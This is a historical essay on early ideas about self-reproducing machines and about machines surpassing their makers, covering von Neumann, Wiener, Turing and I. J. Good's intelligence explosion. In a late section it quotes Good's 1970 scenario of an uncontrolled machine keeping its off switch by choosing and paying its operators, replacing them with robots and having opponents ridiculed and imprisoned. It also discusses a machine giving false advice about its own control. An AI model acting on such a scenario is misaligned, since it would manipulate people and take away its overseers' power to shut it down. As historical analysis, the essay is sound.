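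Nearly five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA, von Neumann pointed out that the description does roughly the job of a gene and that the copier performs the basic act of reproduction, the duplication of genetic material. He added that the comparison is imperfect because a real gene probably contains only general cues, not a complete description of what it helps to build. The logic fits living cells well, but Taylor and Dorin report in *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of their book, that it had little influence on molecular biologists.

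### More complex than its parent

According to the same chapter, von Neumann wanted machines that could evolve as well as reproduce. He excluded cases such as crystal growth, which multiplies a pattern but cannot pass on changes. He hoped to learn how to design immensely complicated machines for hard scientific and engineering problems.

His design allows for such changes if the description specifies a further device, F, in addition to A + B + C. The machine then builds F as well as reproducing itself. Suppose that the part about F takes up a fifth of the description and that the copier makes an error at a random place. Four times out of five, the error falls in the part about A, B and C, and the offspring probably can't reproduce. If it falls in the part about F instead, the offspring can still reproduce, but it and all its descendants build a changed device, F′. Most such changes will make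 F worse, but a few may make it better or more elaborate, and these can accumulate.

Von Neumann concluded from this that machines below some minimum level of complication can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can reproduce or even build "higher entities".

The offspring can be more complex than its parent in two ways. The constructor can build a machine bigger than itself if someone supplies a longer description, but then the extra complexity comes from whoever wrote the description. Without a designer, the increase has to come from copying errors, and something must then favor the better results over the worse ones. Von Neumann showed that such an increase is logically possible, which refutes Hall's objection. He didn't show that it would happen in any particular population of machines or calculate where the threshold lies. He called his results "very crude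 steps" towards a theory.

The threshold also doesn't apply to every kind of reproduction. Von Neumann's design used a constructor that can build anything, but a machine that only has to build itself needs far less. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle quote the researcher Barry McMullin, who calls this universality "absurdly overkill" for self-reproduction.

Floating parts are hard to describe mathematically, so von Neumann followed a suggestion from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and moved the scheme onto an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of a small number of states, and at each time step its next state depends on its current state and the states of its neighbors. A machine in this cellular model is a pattern of squares, and it reproduces by changing the states of blank squares until they form the same pattern. One machine with its description would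 fill about 200,000 squares, more than any computer of the time could handle.

Von Neumann died in 1957, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed and edited his unfinished manuscripts, which appeared as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Programmers did not get even a simplified version of the cellular machine to run until 1995. The design leaves out fuel and repair, so turning it into a working factory would be much harder than turning it into a working program.

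### Wooden blocks and a yawn

In 1957 Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, built something simpler from two kinds of wooden block, A and B, that could hook together in the order A-B or B-A. When he put loose blocks in a narrow channel and shook it, they collided but never joined. When he added one linked pair, the loose blocks that ran into it tilted and hooked together too, always in the same order as the original pair, so an A-B pair produced more A-B pairs.

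Penrose considered his blocks to be self-reproducing machines, not just models of them. But the pair contributes very little to its own reproduction, since Penrose cut the blocks to link in this way, built the channel and did the shaking. Ashby, who had built the homeostat, made a similar point in 1962 when he observed that a yawn reproduces itself if the surroundings contain people. A thing can always reproduce if its environment does enough of the work, just as clover reproduces with the help of bees and Butler's steam engines did with the help of engineers. Von Neumann's machine is impressive because its surroundings only have to supply parts far simpler than the machine itself.

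### Wiener copies a black box

Von Neumann's machine needs a description to work from. In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, Warren McCulloch, who had come to brain research from philosophy and mathematics by way of psychology, said that he envied him this more than anything. Psychiatrists, he said, had to deal with "an alien, or enemy's, machine" and had no blueprint. Wiener later proposed a way of copying a machine without a blueprint. He put the mathematics into a new chapter of the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961) and an explanation in words into *God and Golem, Inc.*

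How a machine could reproduce itself depends on what counts as a copy. Wiener distinguished a pictorial image, which looks like the original, from an operative image, which does what the original does. Pygmalion's statue was a pictorial image of the woman he wanted, and it became an operative one when the gods brought it to life. Wiener treated a machine as a device that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones, so any other device that produces the same outputs from the same inputs is an operative image of it, whatever it looks like.

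Engineers call a machine they cannot see inside a black box. Testing every possible input would show what it does but would take forever, so Wiener fed it random electrical noise instead. Given enough time, random noise will match any message of limited length as closely as anyone likes, so the machine's response to noise contains its response to every other input.

The same noise also goes into a set of standard components, G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on, whose construction is known. Wiener chose components from which an engineer can approximate any stable machine by adding up their outputs in the right proportions. The output y of the black box is then

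y = c₁G₁ + c₂G₂ + c₃G₃ + …

and copying the machine means finding the numbers c₁, c₂, c₃. The components have two properties that make this easy. If ⟨ ⟩ stands for the average over a long run of noise, then the average of any component's output multiplied by itself is 1, and the average of two different components' outputs multiplied together is 0. To find any of the numbers, it is enough to multiply the black box's output by the output of the matching component and take the average:

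cₙ = ⟨y · Gₙ⟩

Suppose the black box computes y = 3G₁ − 2G₂, but nobody outside knows this. Multiplying y by G₁ and averaging gives 3⟨G₁G₁⟩ − 2⟨G₂G₁⟩, which is 3 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 3. Doing the same with G₂ gives 3 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2. Every other component gives 0. If we simplify by letting G₁ and G₂ be only +1 or −1, four moments are enough to check the sums.

| Moment | G₁ | G₂ | y | y × G₁ | y × G₂ |
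|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

The copy is a second set of standard components, each with a dial that sets how much it contributes. Turning the dials to 3, −2 and 0 makes the copy behave like the black box. Wiener noted that the averages could set the dials directly, without anyone reading a meter. A blank machine capable of many functions would then take on the function of the machine beside it.

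The method copies only a machine's function. The copy of a black box full of vacuum tubes may be made of entirely different parts, and it is only as exact as the dials and the number of components allow. Somebody also has to supply the components, the noise and the multiplying equipment. In *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin rightly object that the original plays no active part in its own reproduction. The copy doesn't inherit the equipment that made it, whereas each of von Neumann's machines contains its own constructor and copier. Wiener's scheme is really a way for an apparatus to copy other machines automatically.

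Wiener pointed out that machine reproduction allows heredity. If a dial that should read 3 reads 2.9 in one copy, and the apparatus then copies that copy, the next machine starts from 2.9. Such errors supply the variation that natural selection needs, and later copies preserve them. But Wiener did not say what would select among the machines.

### Is living reproduction different in kind?

When Wiener described this to philosophers and biochemists, they told him that any resemblance to life was superficial. They argued that the fine chemical structure of a machine's iron and brass has nothing to do with its function, while living matter is organized for its purpose down to the molecules. Biochemists also knew by then how living matter multiplies. The two strands of DNA separate, and each gathers the pieces needed to rebuild the other.

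Wiener agreed that the details were different. He had offered only an existence proof, one example showing that something is possible, and had never claimed that animals reproduce his way. He answered that living things are probably not alive below the level of molecules either, and that the fine structure of the newer solid-state electronics does matter to how they work. He thought that rejecting an analogy without proof was as dangerous as asserting one without evidence, and that refusing to consider a disturbing idea has "no particular ethical merit".

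This is a good defense of asking the question. Wiener also suggested that genes might communicate with the surrounding nutrients by some kind of radiation, but the biochemists had a better explanation: the pieces drift into place and bond chemically, helped by enzymes. Their account of DNA is still compatible with machine reproduction, because a strand that serves as a template for its partner does much the same job as von Neumann's copier. Their objection therefore counts against Wiener's dials but tends to support von Neumann.

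### Possible, insulting or dangerous

Writers on self-reproducing machines often slid between three views: that such machines are possible, that the idea is troubling, and that the machines would be dangerous. A person can hold the first view without the second, or the second without the third.

Wiener thought machines could reproduce themselves and that people resisted the idea mainly out of hurt pride. People had more or less got used to being compared to apes, he wrote, but found being compared to machines even more offensive. He also wrote that two hundred years earlier the Inquisition would have burned a scholar who claimed to make machines that learned or multiplied, unless he could promise gold to some great patron. Butler had likewise opened his letter by promising to humble his readers' pride. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov did not share this discomfort. In lectures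 in 1961 and 1962, he said that a materialist can have no fundamental argument against self-reproducing machines that improve with each generation, and that people should take satisfaction in being able to create them.

In the pages after his copying scheme, Wiener condemned people who use automation for personal profit or nuclear war, and compared them to sorcerers. He did not claim that reproduction made machines dangerous, and his charge against these people would be just as serious if no machine ever copied another.

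The fear that machines would multiply and replace people appeared mostly in fiction. Taylor and Dorin find it the most prominent theme of the whole period, and most of the writers they discuss thought the evolution of cleverer machines inevitable. In Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953), an army builds killer robots that repair and manufacture themselves, and the robots become too dangerous for their designers to go near. Karel Čapek was unusual in asking, in his play *R.U.R.*, whether people could control the robots' reproduction. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is closer to Butler's other worry, and shows people growing feeble as a machine does everything for them. Taylor and Dorin warn that the writers they discuss were predominantly young white men and may have been inclined to pessimism.

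After a film of Penrose's wooden blocks was shown at a genetics congress in Montreal in 1958, the *Montreal Gazette* feared that such work could lead to a self-replicator that got out of control, and called the implications "a little terrifying". The blocks themselves were harmless, since they did nothing unless someone shook them.

Exponential growth is a better reason to worry than the blocks. If a machine makes one copy of itself a day, and every copy does the same, there are 1,024 machines after ten days and more than a billion after thirty. Real machines would run short of materials or energy well before that. But unlike an ordinary machine, one that reproduces can pass a fault on to a thousand others before anyone notices.

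The other reason is that self-reproducing machines might stop serving their designer's purpose. Wiener called natural selection a kind of learning by the race. His definition of learning requires a criterion of merit, which in natural selection is leaving descendants, and nobody chooses that criterion. A designer may want machines that make steel, but if the machines reproduce with errors, those that reproduce best will spread, whether or not they make steel. Wiener didn't draw this conclusion, although it follows easily from what he wrote.

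In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian researcher, began running artificial evolution on von Neumann's computer in Princeton. He filled a row of squares with whole numbers that copied themselves into other squares. When two copies collided, his rules changed the number. At first he got nothing more complex than individual numbers. When he changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another, groups of numbers began to reproduce together.

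In 1959 and 1960 Barricelli tried to get his groups of numbers to do something useful. When two groups competed for the same square, they played a simple board game for it, and the computer read 16 of each group's numbers as its strategy. In several runs the groups became better players. In at least one, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a parasite evolved that never learned to play well on its own, relied on its host to win games, and disrupted the host's further improvement. Barricelli wanted skill at the game, but the rules rewarded occupying squares. This happened in one small simulation, so it shows only that the problem can arise.

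Some scientists had already suggested limiting the evolution of artificial life. The physicist J. D. Bernal wrote in 1929 that people would surely create artificial life but would not let it evolve freely except in experiments. In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", floating or crawling factories that would take materials from air, water and soil, build copies of themselves and yield useful products. He guessed that developing them might take five to ten years and $50 million to $70 million if all went well. He wanted them to multiply faster than money grows at compound interest, but he advised against giving them the ability to evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics".

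The advice is sensible but harder to follow than it sounds, because copying errors could let the machines evolve even if no engineer intended it. To prevent this, a machine would have to check each copy of its description and scrap the faulty ones, and the checking equipment would need checking too. Moore's plants have not been built, so nobody has had to try this with them. The closest widespread equivalent is the computer virus, which reproduces using what is already installed on the computers it infects.

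### Von Neumann on danger

Von Neumann had done more than anyone to show that machines could reproduce, but he did not single them out as a threat. He wrote about the dangers of technology in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), soon after joining the Atomic Energy Commission. He discussed nuclear power, automation, faster communications and control of the climate, but did not mention self-reproducing machines.

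He argued that the industrial revolution had been fairly safe because it always had more room to expand, but by the 1950s it was running out of room on Earth. New weapons could ruin a large country faster than anyone could devise a defense, and a government that changed its own climate would change everyone else's. He mentioned that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He thought the danger came from the same power that makes technology useful, so he called it "intrinsic" rather than blaming any particularly wicked invention.

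Von Neumann saw no point in banning whichever technology looked worst. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Governments had tried hard to keep military science apart from the rest, and had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. Any ban would have to cover the whole world, and whoever cheated would gain a military advantage. An authority strong enough to prevent cheating could exist only if the world had already solved its political problems. Butler had joked that people must destroy all their machines or admit to being slaves. Von Neumann agreed that only an end to all technical progress would work, but thought people would never accept it. In a passage reprinted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he instead put his hope in a long series of small, correct decisions.

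His case against bans has held up only in part. Since 1987 governments have phased out most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, by treaty and without a world government. But those chemicals had little military value and had substitutes. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons went more as he expected, since the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program.

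## Who argued that machines would outstrip their makers, and on what grounds?

Von Neumann showed that a machine could build something more complicated than itself, but he did not claim that it would be more intelligent than people. Turing and the statistician I. J. Good did expect machines to become more intelligent than people. They had worked together on German codes during the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center. They also talked about intelligent machines there, according to Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book about Good's idea. In 1951, Turing told radio audiences that thinking machines would probably overtake people and take control. Good spent the next two decades working out how that might happen.

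### Turing on the radio

The BBC broadcast the first talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), on May 15, 1951. In it, Turing mainly defended the habit of calling computers brains. He argued that if any machine can properly be called a brain, then any digital computer can. This follows from his result of the 1930s that one computing machine can do the work of any other. If the brain is also a machine of this kind, a computer with enough memory and speed could imitate it, though the argument doesn't include a method for writing the program.

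Turing then warned that a machine that could think might think more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" He said that people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede people. Hardly anyone disputed that possibility, he said, but nobody worried about it, because pigs and rats had lived alongside people for ages without getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote".

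Turing conceded in his talk that people might keep the upper hand by turning off the machines' power, but said they would still be humiliated. He did not examine whether turning off the power would work. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* treats this concession as a joke with some common sense in it.

Turing (1951) went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, his other talk of that year, which he gave on a discussion program that the BBC produced in Manchester. He asked listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible. He expected great opposition to building them, including from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought the intellectuals were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

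Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

These are good reasons to expect machines to surpass people once they can learn equally well. When a great surgeon dies, much of her skill is lost and her students have to build it up again, while a machine could keep everything it had learned. But Turing didn't estimate how fast the machines would improve, or explain why greater intelligence would give them power. The most intelligent people in a country do not usually run it. Butler, whose conclusion Turing adopted, had at least offered an explanation, which was that people would come to depend on machines.

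### Argument or provocation?

Turing enjoyed annoying people on this subject. In June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture listing things machines would never do, such as write a sonnet because of emotions they had felt. When *The Times* asked Turing for a reply, he said he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms in any field. He added that the comparison with sonnets was perhaps a little unfair, because another machine would be a better judge of a sonnet written by a machine. A Benedictine monk then wrote to the newspaper urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's program, and the *British Medical Journal* supposed that Turing had not meant to be taken too seriously.

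Turing probably meant it. He made much the same claims in a 1948 report and in his 1950 paper, before either broadcast, and he consistently aimed the jokes at intellectuals. He thought they were especially unwilling to admit that people could have rivals in intelligence, because they valued the power of thinking most and had the most to lose. In 1948 he called this objection purely emotional and said it didn't really need refuting.

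In the two talks, Turing argued seriously that thinking machines are possible and made a short, plausible case that they would overtake people. His sentence about control is closer to provocation. He offered no evidence for it, proposed no precautions, and seems to have liked the idea of humbling his colleagues.

### Good's explosion

Neither of Turing's reasons involves machines designing other machines. Good made that the center of his argument. He later traced the idea to a book review he had published in 1951, the same year as Turing's talks, but he set it out most clearly in a lecture at IBM's research center in New York State in December 1958. The subject was Rosenblatt's Perceptron. (Barrat says that IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron in 1960, which is too late.)

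In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) defined learning almost as Wiener did a few years later, but added a second level. At this level, which he called learning of type II, a learner can also improve how it changes its procedure, and higher levels follow the same pattern. Samuel's checkers program learned which features of the board mattered, but could not improve how it learned.

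On the last page, Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He wrote that "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur." People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. This might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

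He also expected very little warning, because a mechanical brain would probably not be much use until it was close to some critical size. People would then pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many superb ones. He therefore favored trying to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would produce useful results earlier, lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

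In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good argued that the last steps toward an intelligent machine would be easy. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of them were spent in human form. Good inferred that the hardest part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably build one equal to a baby, and for a little more, one equal to the baby Newton or better. They would educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

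How long evolution took to produce an ability is a poor guide to how hard that ability is to engineer. Computers played master-level chess decades ago, when no robot could scramble over rocks as well as a lizard. Machines' abilities do not fall on a single scale from lizard to Newton, which also makes it hard to say when a machine has surpassed people.

The best-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), came out of talks that Good gave in 1962 and 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then takes three steps:

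1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

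His forecasts of the date were wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, with a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. His forecast of the design was much more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that people would train partly by reward and punishment and that would handle ordinary language with ease. Apart from his suggestion that the artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radios, that is a fair description of today's leading AI systems.

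### From better designers to an explosion

Taken strictly, the first two premises imply only that the machine would be better than people at designing machines, not that it could design one better than itself.

Good left out a step that fills most of the gap. If people use all their skill to produce machine 1, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their best effort, which was machine 1 itself. That gives machine 2, a better designer still, and so on. The reasoning fails if machine 1 is already close to the best machine anyone could build, or if a better design requires something that intelligence can't replace, such as years of experiments. Even if every machine is better than the last, the improvements may be large or tiny.

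How capable the machines can become depends on the size of each improvement. If the first machine has a capability of 1 and each generation is 1.5 times as capable as the last, capability grows without limit. If instead the first redesign adds 1 and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, capability never reaches 3.

| Redesigns | Each machine 1.5 times as capable as the last | Each gain half the last |
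|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 58 | just under 3 |

In the first case, ten generations multiply capability by about 58, and growth has no limit. In the second, the gains add up to no more than 2, however many generations there are. Every machine in both columns is better than its designer, so both fit Good's premises. Early results are also misleading, because the second column is still ahead after two redesigns. In reality it would be even harder to tell the two cases apart, because there is no agreed unit for measuring whether one machine is 1.5 times as intelligent as another.

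Speed matters too, since Good explained in 1962 that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had happened before in any science. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all ten are finished in less than four years. If each takes twice as long instead, perhaps because the easy improvements come first, the ten take 2,046 years. The final gain would still be 58-fold, but it would come too slowly to be explosive in Good's sense.

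The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. He gave little support for this figure, though he pointed out that electronic parts might run about a million times as fast as neurons. But the brain has billions of neurons working at once, and he wasn't sure how far speed could make up for that.

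He also took the possibility that machines might reach a ceiling more seriously in 1962 than in 1965. At that ceiling, they would be "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up and would write uninspired music. In a note he suggested that this could happen because a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organize, just as companies and countries can grow too large. He still thought a ceiling was unlikely, and he hoped that if there was one, specially bred human geniuses would get past it.

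The question has become practical because, by late 2026, AI systems write most of the code and do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies. The employees who called in July for tools to slow automated AI development evidently thought it might get out of control.

People disagree about whether AI's help with research speeds itself up as Good expected. Suppose that programming takes up 40 percent of the work of developing a model, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole job then takes 64 percent of the time it used to, so it goes about 1.56 times as fast. If a better model makes the programming ten times as fast again, the whole job gets only about 6 percent faster, because almost all the remaining time goes into other work, such as running experiments and checking the results. On these figures, the gains shrink even faster than in the second column of the table. They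 could keep compounding if AI also took over the rest of the work, or found ways to learn as much from fewer experiments. A rise in the amount of code AI writes is therefore weak evidence for an explosion. The time between generations of models, and how much each one improves on the last, would be better evidence.

### Docile enough to tell us

Good's condition was that the ultraintelligent machine would explain to people how to control it. He did not claim that they would know how without its help.

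This condition is close to circular. If the machine is not docile, it may give false advice, and people who are much less intelligent may not notice. If it is docile, they already have much of the control they were asking about. The condition is still useful in one situation, when the first machine is docile and people want its help controlling later, more capable ones. Even then, besides being docile, the machine would have to know the answer, and people would have to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which Wiener's Roman master also had trouble doing with his Greek slave.

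By 1970 Good had considered what a machine that was not docile might do about the off switch. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline posted on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the passage. The machine could recommend its own operators and see that they were well paid. It could choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned. Good wrote that people should therefore watch the motivation of the machines, as they should with politicians. He wanted someone to start an association to study the subject, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

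Good improved on Turing's remark about the power supply by noticing that a clever machine might influence who controlled the switch. Turing had pictured a person ready to turn the machine off and a machine that did nothing about it.

In 1982 Good applied his earlier solution to ethics. He wrote that philosophers were nowhere near solving their problems after 2,500 years, so designing an ethical machine might be hard. He could not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve those problems. This too would require people to trust the machine before they had made it trustworthy.

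### From survival to extinction

Good opened the 1965 paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He wrote it during the Cold War and thought such a machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, or a "megakeynes".

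But he also said in the same passage that the sign of this value was uncertain, meaning the machine might do enormous harm instead of enormous good. He thought the human race might become redundant, and he asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle one when it became obsolete. In 1962 he had wanted the United Nations to control a single machine, in case several came into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he thought the two machines would presumably meet at a summit and decide to join together. "Oracles of the world unite!" he wrote, and it is hard to know how seriously he meant it.

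The evidence that Good changed his mind about the intelligence explosion is a short third-person biography of himself that he wrote in 1998, when he was 82 and the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. After Good's death in 2009, his longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat from memory about the change of mind, and then found a copy of the biography among Good's papers.

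In the biography, as Barrat quotes it, Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were "lemmings".

This is good evidence, because the words are Good's own and Pendleton remembered the change before she found the document. But it is only a few sentences in a playful biography, known through one writer, and Good wrote only that he suspected it. Virginia Tech reissued Good's paper in 2005 with the old opening sentence, but that is weak evidence against the change because reprints normally keep the original wording.

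Good's views also changed less than the switch from "survival" to "extinction" suggests. He had mentioned extermination as early as 1959, and in 1998 he still believed that machines would surpass people. He had lost confidence that people would manage it well, because he expected rivalry between countries to stop anyone from holding back. He no longer expected that rivalry to end with the countries' machines joining together, as in his joke about the summit conference.

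### Wiener's "if ever"

Wiener did not share Turing and Good's expectation. In February 1964, U.S. News & World Report asked him whether machines might learn more than people. "Certainly not now and certainly not for a long time, if ever," he said. If they did, it would be because people had stopped learning. He thought people learned more easily than machines. Computers, he said, were extremely good at working fast on well-presented data, but far worse than people at handling data that "haven't yet jelled". He said computer intuition was at a much lower level than people's, though he did not call it impossible, and that it wasn't economical to make machines do what people did so much better.

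Good was nearer the truth than Wiener on this point. In 1965 he estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and said that a machine could already store that many. He thought the hard part was recalling the right one. Today's language models take in far more text than anyone could read and work well with messy questions. They have also proved theorems that mathematicians could not. Wiener was right about the machines of 1964, but his "if ever" now looks much too cautious.

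Wiener's warnings do not depend on that forecast. A bottle factory can bankrupt its owner without being more intelligent than he is, and a machine with a badly chosen score can start a nuclear war if it acts before anyone can stop it. Someone could therefore reject Good's argument because they think its gains would soon die away, and still need to answer Wiener's warnings.

The same interviewer asked whether Wiener agreed that people would build machines smarter than themselves. Wiener replied that if the man isn't smarter than the machine, it is "just too bad", but the machine will not have assassinated anyone. "That will be suicide," he said. Good's story about the off switch partly supports this view. The machine in the story is cleverer than its operators, but it first gets past them by making recommendations about staff and pay, and it succeeds only because people accept them.

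## Can people hand a decision, and the blame for it, to a machine?

In Good's story about the off switch, the operators lose control by accepting one recommendation after another. Wiener had already written in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* that nobody who understood the danger would let a machine choose between good and evil "without continuing to accept a full responsibility for that choice".

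The statement sounds contradictory, because a person who transfers a responsibility normally no longer has it. It makes sense if the machine takes over only the work of deciding. A judge can let a program calculate a sentence, but if he imposes it, he has to defend it as if he had worked it out himself.

### Know-how and know-what

Wiener thought Americans were especially likely to forget this, because they had plenty of know-how, the skill to achieve a purpose, but very little of what he called "know-what", the judgment about which purposes to pursue.

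Wiener's example was a prominent American engineer who bought an expensive player-piano, a piano that plays itself. Within a week or two, it was clear that he had bought it for its mechanism and had little interest in the music. Wiener thought this a fine attitude in a second-year high-school student, but left readers to judge how fine it was in a man on whom the country's future depended.

The engineer's attitude was harmless in his hobby, because a piano can do little damage whatever its owner wants from it, but it would be dangerous in someone designing a system to choose bombing targets. He might be so absorbed in the system's speed and accuracy that he never asked whether anyone should bomb those targets.

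Wiener thought people had to supply the know-what, or choice of goals, themselves. He told U.S. News & World Report in 1964 that an automaton may give people what they ask for, "but it won't tell you what to ask for". That is no longer true, since a person can now ask a language model which career to choose, or what a new charity should aim for, and get sensible suggestions. Somebody still has to decide whether to follow them, but good advice makes it easier to forget that there is a decision to make.

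### Machines made of people

Wiener extended the argument to armies, government bureaus, large laboratories and corporations. When an organization uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it matters little that they are made of flesh and blood. Anyone who entrusts a decision to such an organization needs to ask it the right question, just as with a computer.

Suppose a welfare office stops a family's payments by mistake. The clerk followed the rule, the supervisor checked only that the clerk had followed it, and the official who wrote the rule retired years ago. No one in the office thinks the decision was theirs. Even if the office has no computer, the family is no better off than if a program had stopped the payments.

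Wiener wrote that a version of Dubarle's governing machine was already working on both sides of the Cold War. It was a technique rather than a single device, based on the theory of games and used by "a machine-like group of men devoted to the formation of policy".

The comparison is limited because a clerk, unlike a rod, can object to what the rest of the machine is doing. Wiener allowed for this when he complained that such organizations did not use people "in their full right as responsible human beings", which assumes that they are still responsible. His complaint also suggests that people were using systems to avoid blame long before any computer could learn.

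### The gadget worshipper

Ten years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener described the kind of person who most wants to hand decisions to machines, an engineer or organizer of engineering whom he called the gadget worshipper. Wiener objected to two of this person's motives, but not to curiosity about automatic machines, which he thought it foolish to limit.

Wiener described the gadget worshipper as impatient with people because they are undependable and unpredictable. He said you could recognize such a man by his subordinates, who are meek, hard-working and of little use once they stop carrying out his ideas. A machine suits him even better because it is fast and obedient, and if he does something morally doubtful, it will never reprove him, "even to the extent of a questioning glance". He therefore loses a warning that even a timid assistant might have given him.

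The other motive is to avoid blame for a dangerous decision by placing the responsibility on chance, on superiors whose policies one cannot question, or on "a mechanical device which one cannot fully understand but which ...". The difficulty of understanding a learning machine appeals to such a person, because if he understood it, he would have to say whether he agreed with it.

Wiener gave several examples:

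- Shipwrecked castaways draw lots to decide which of them the others will eat first.
- Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, told the Israeli court trying him that he had followed orders.
- Some members of a firing squad receive blank cartridges, so that each man can think he may not have fired a real bullet.
- The official who pushes the button in the next atomic war, on whichever side, will soothe his conscience in the same way.

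Drawing lots is easier to defend than the rest. The castaways may have no better way to choose, and a lottery gives everyone the same chance. But they still have to justify killing anyone, because the lottery settles only who dies.

The firing squad is the clearest case. If one of five rifles holds a blank, each man has a one-in-five chance of having fired it, so none of them can be sure he fired a live round. But each man knows he agreed to take part in a shooting that he expected to kill the prisoner.

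Wiener was guessing about the official at the button, although he called the prediction unquestionable. He also admitted that the wish to shift blame is hard to establish in any particular case. A general who relies on a computer may have that motive, or he may believe that the computer is better at the job.

Wiener described a dinner at which a group of doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, speculated that medicine might one day overcome old age. He found this terrifying, above all for doctors, because humanity could not survive if everyone lived indefinitely, so almost every death would become somebody's decision. He then asked what would happen if people left such decisions to "an inexorable machine". The temptation to do so could be strong, since a hospital committee could then tell each family that the machine had chosen.

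### Simony and sorcery

Wiener called the misuse of automation simony or sorcery. Simony is the buying and selling of church offices and the spiritual powers that go with them. It is named after Simon Magus, who in the Bible offers Saint Peter money for the power to work miracles. Wiener imagined Simon's hurt surprise when Peter turned down what seemed an honorable bargain. He compared it to a businessman's reaction when an inventor refuses a flattering offer, as Wiener himself had done.

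Wiener explained sorcery through the Black Mass. Its participants agree with orthodox Christians that a priest really can turn bread into the body of Christ, and that the consecrated bread can then work further miracles. Their sin is to use this power for personal advantage. Wiener chose the comparison because both groups regard the power itself as good. He also thought the power of automation was good, but he condemned anyone who would use it for personal profit or to start a nuclear war.

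Wiener wrote that as long as people keep any sense of right and wrong, using great powers for base purposes is the moral equivalent of sorcery, whether or not they believe in God. The comparison also implies that people can't shift the blame to a machine, since nobody would excuse a sorcerer because the spell did the harm.

His definition is too broad, however, because almost every company that installs an automatic machine hopes to profit from it, and most do nothing comparable to starting a nuclear war. The charge is more convincing against people who take the profit and leave others to face a danger they never examined.

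In the 1964 interview, Wiener made his case without theology. He said there would be trouble if people let the machines decide how they should be used, out of excessive worship or an unwillingness to make decisions, "whether you call it laziness or cowardice". Making a program's advice quicker to check might get a lazy manager to check it, but not a cowardly one, who avoids checking because he would then have to take responsibility for the result.

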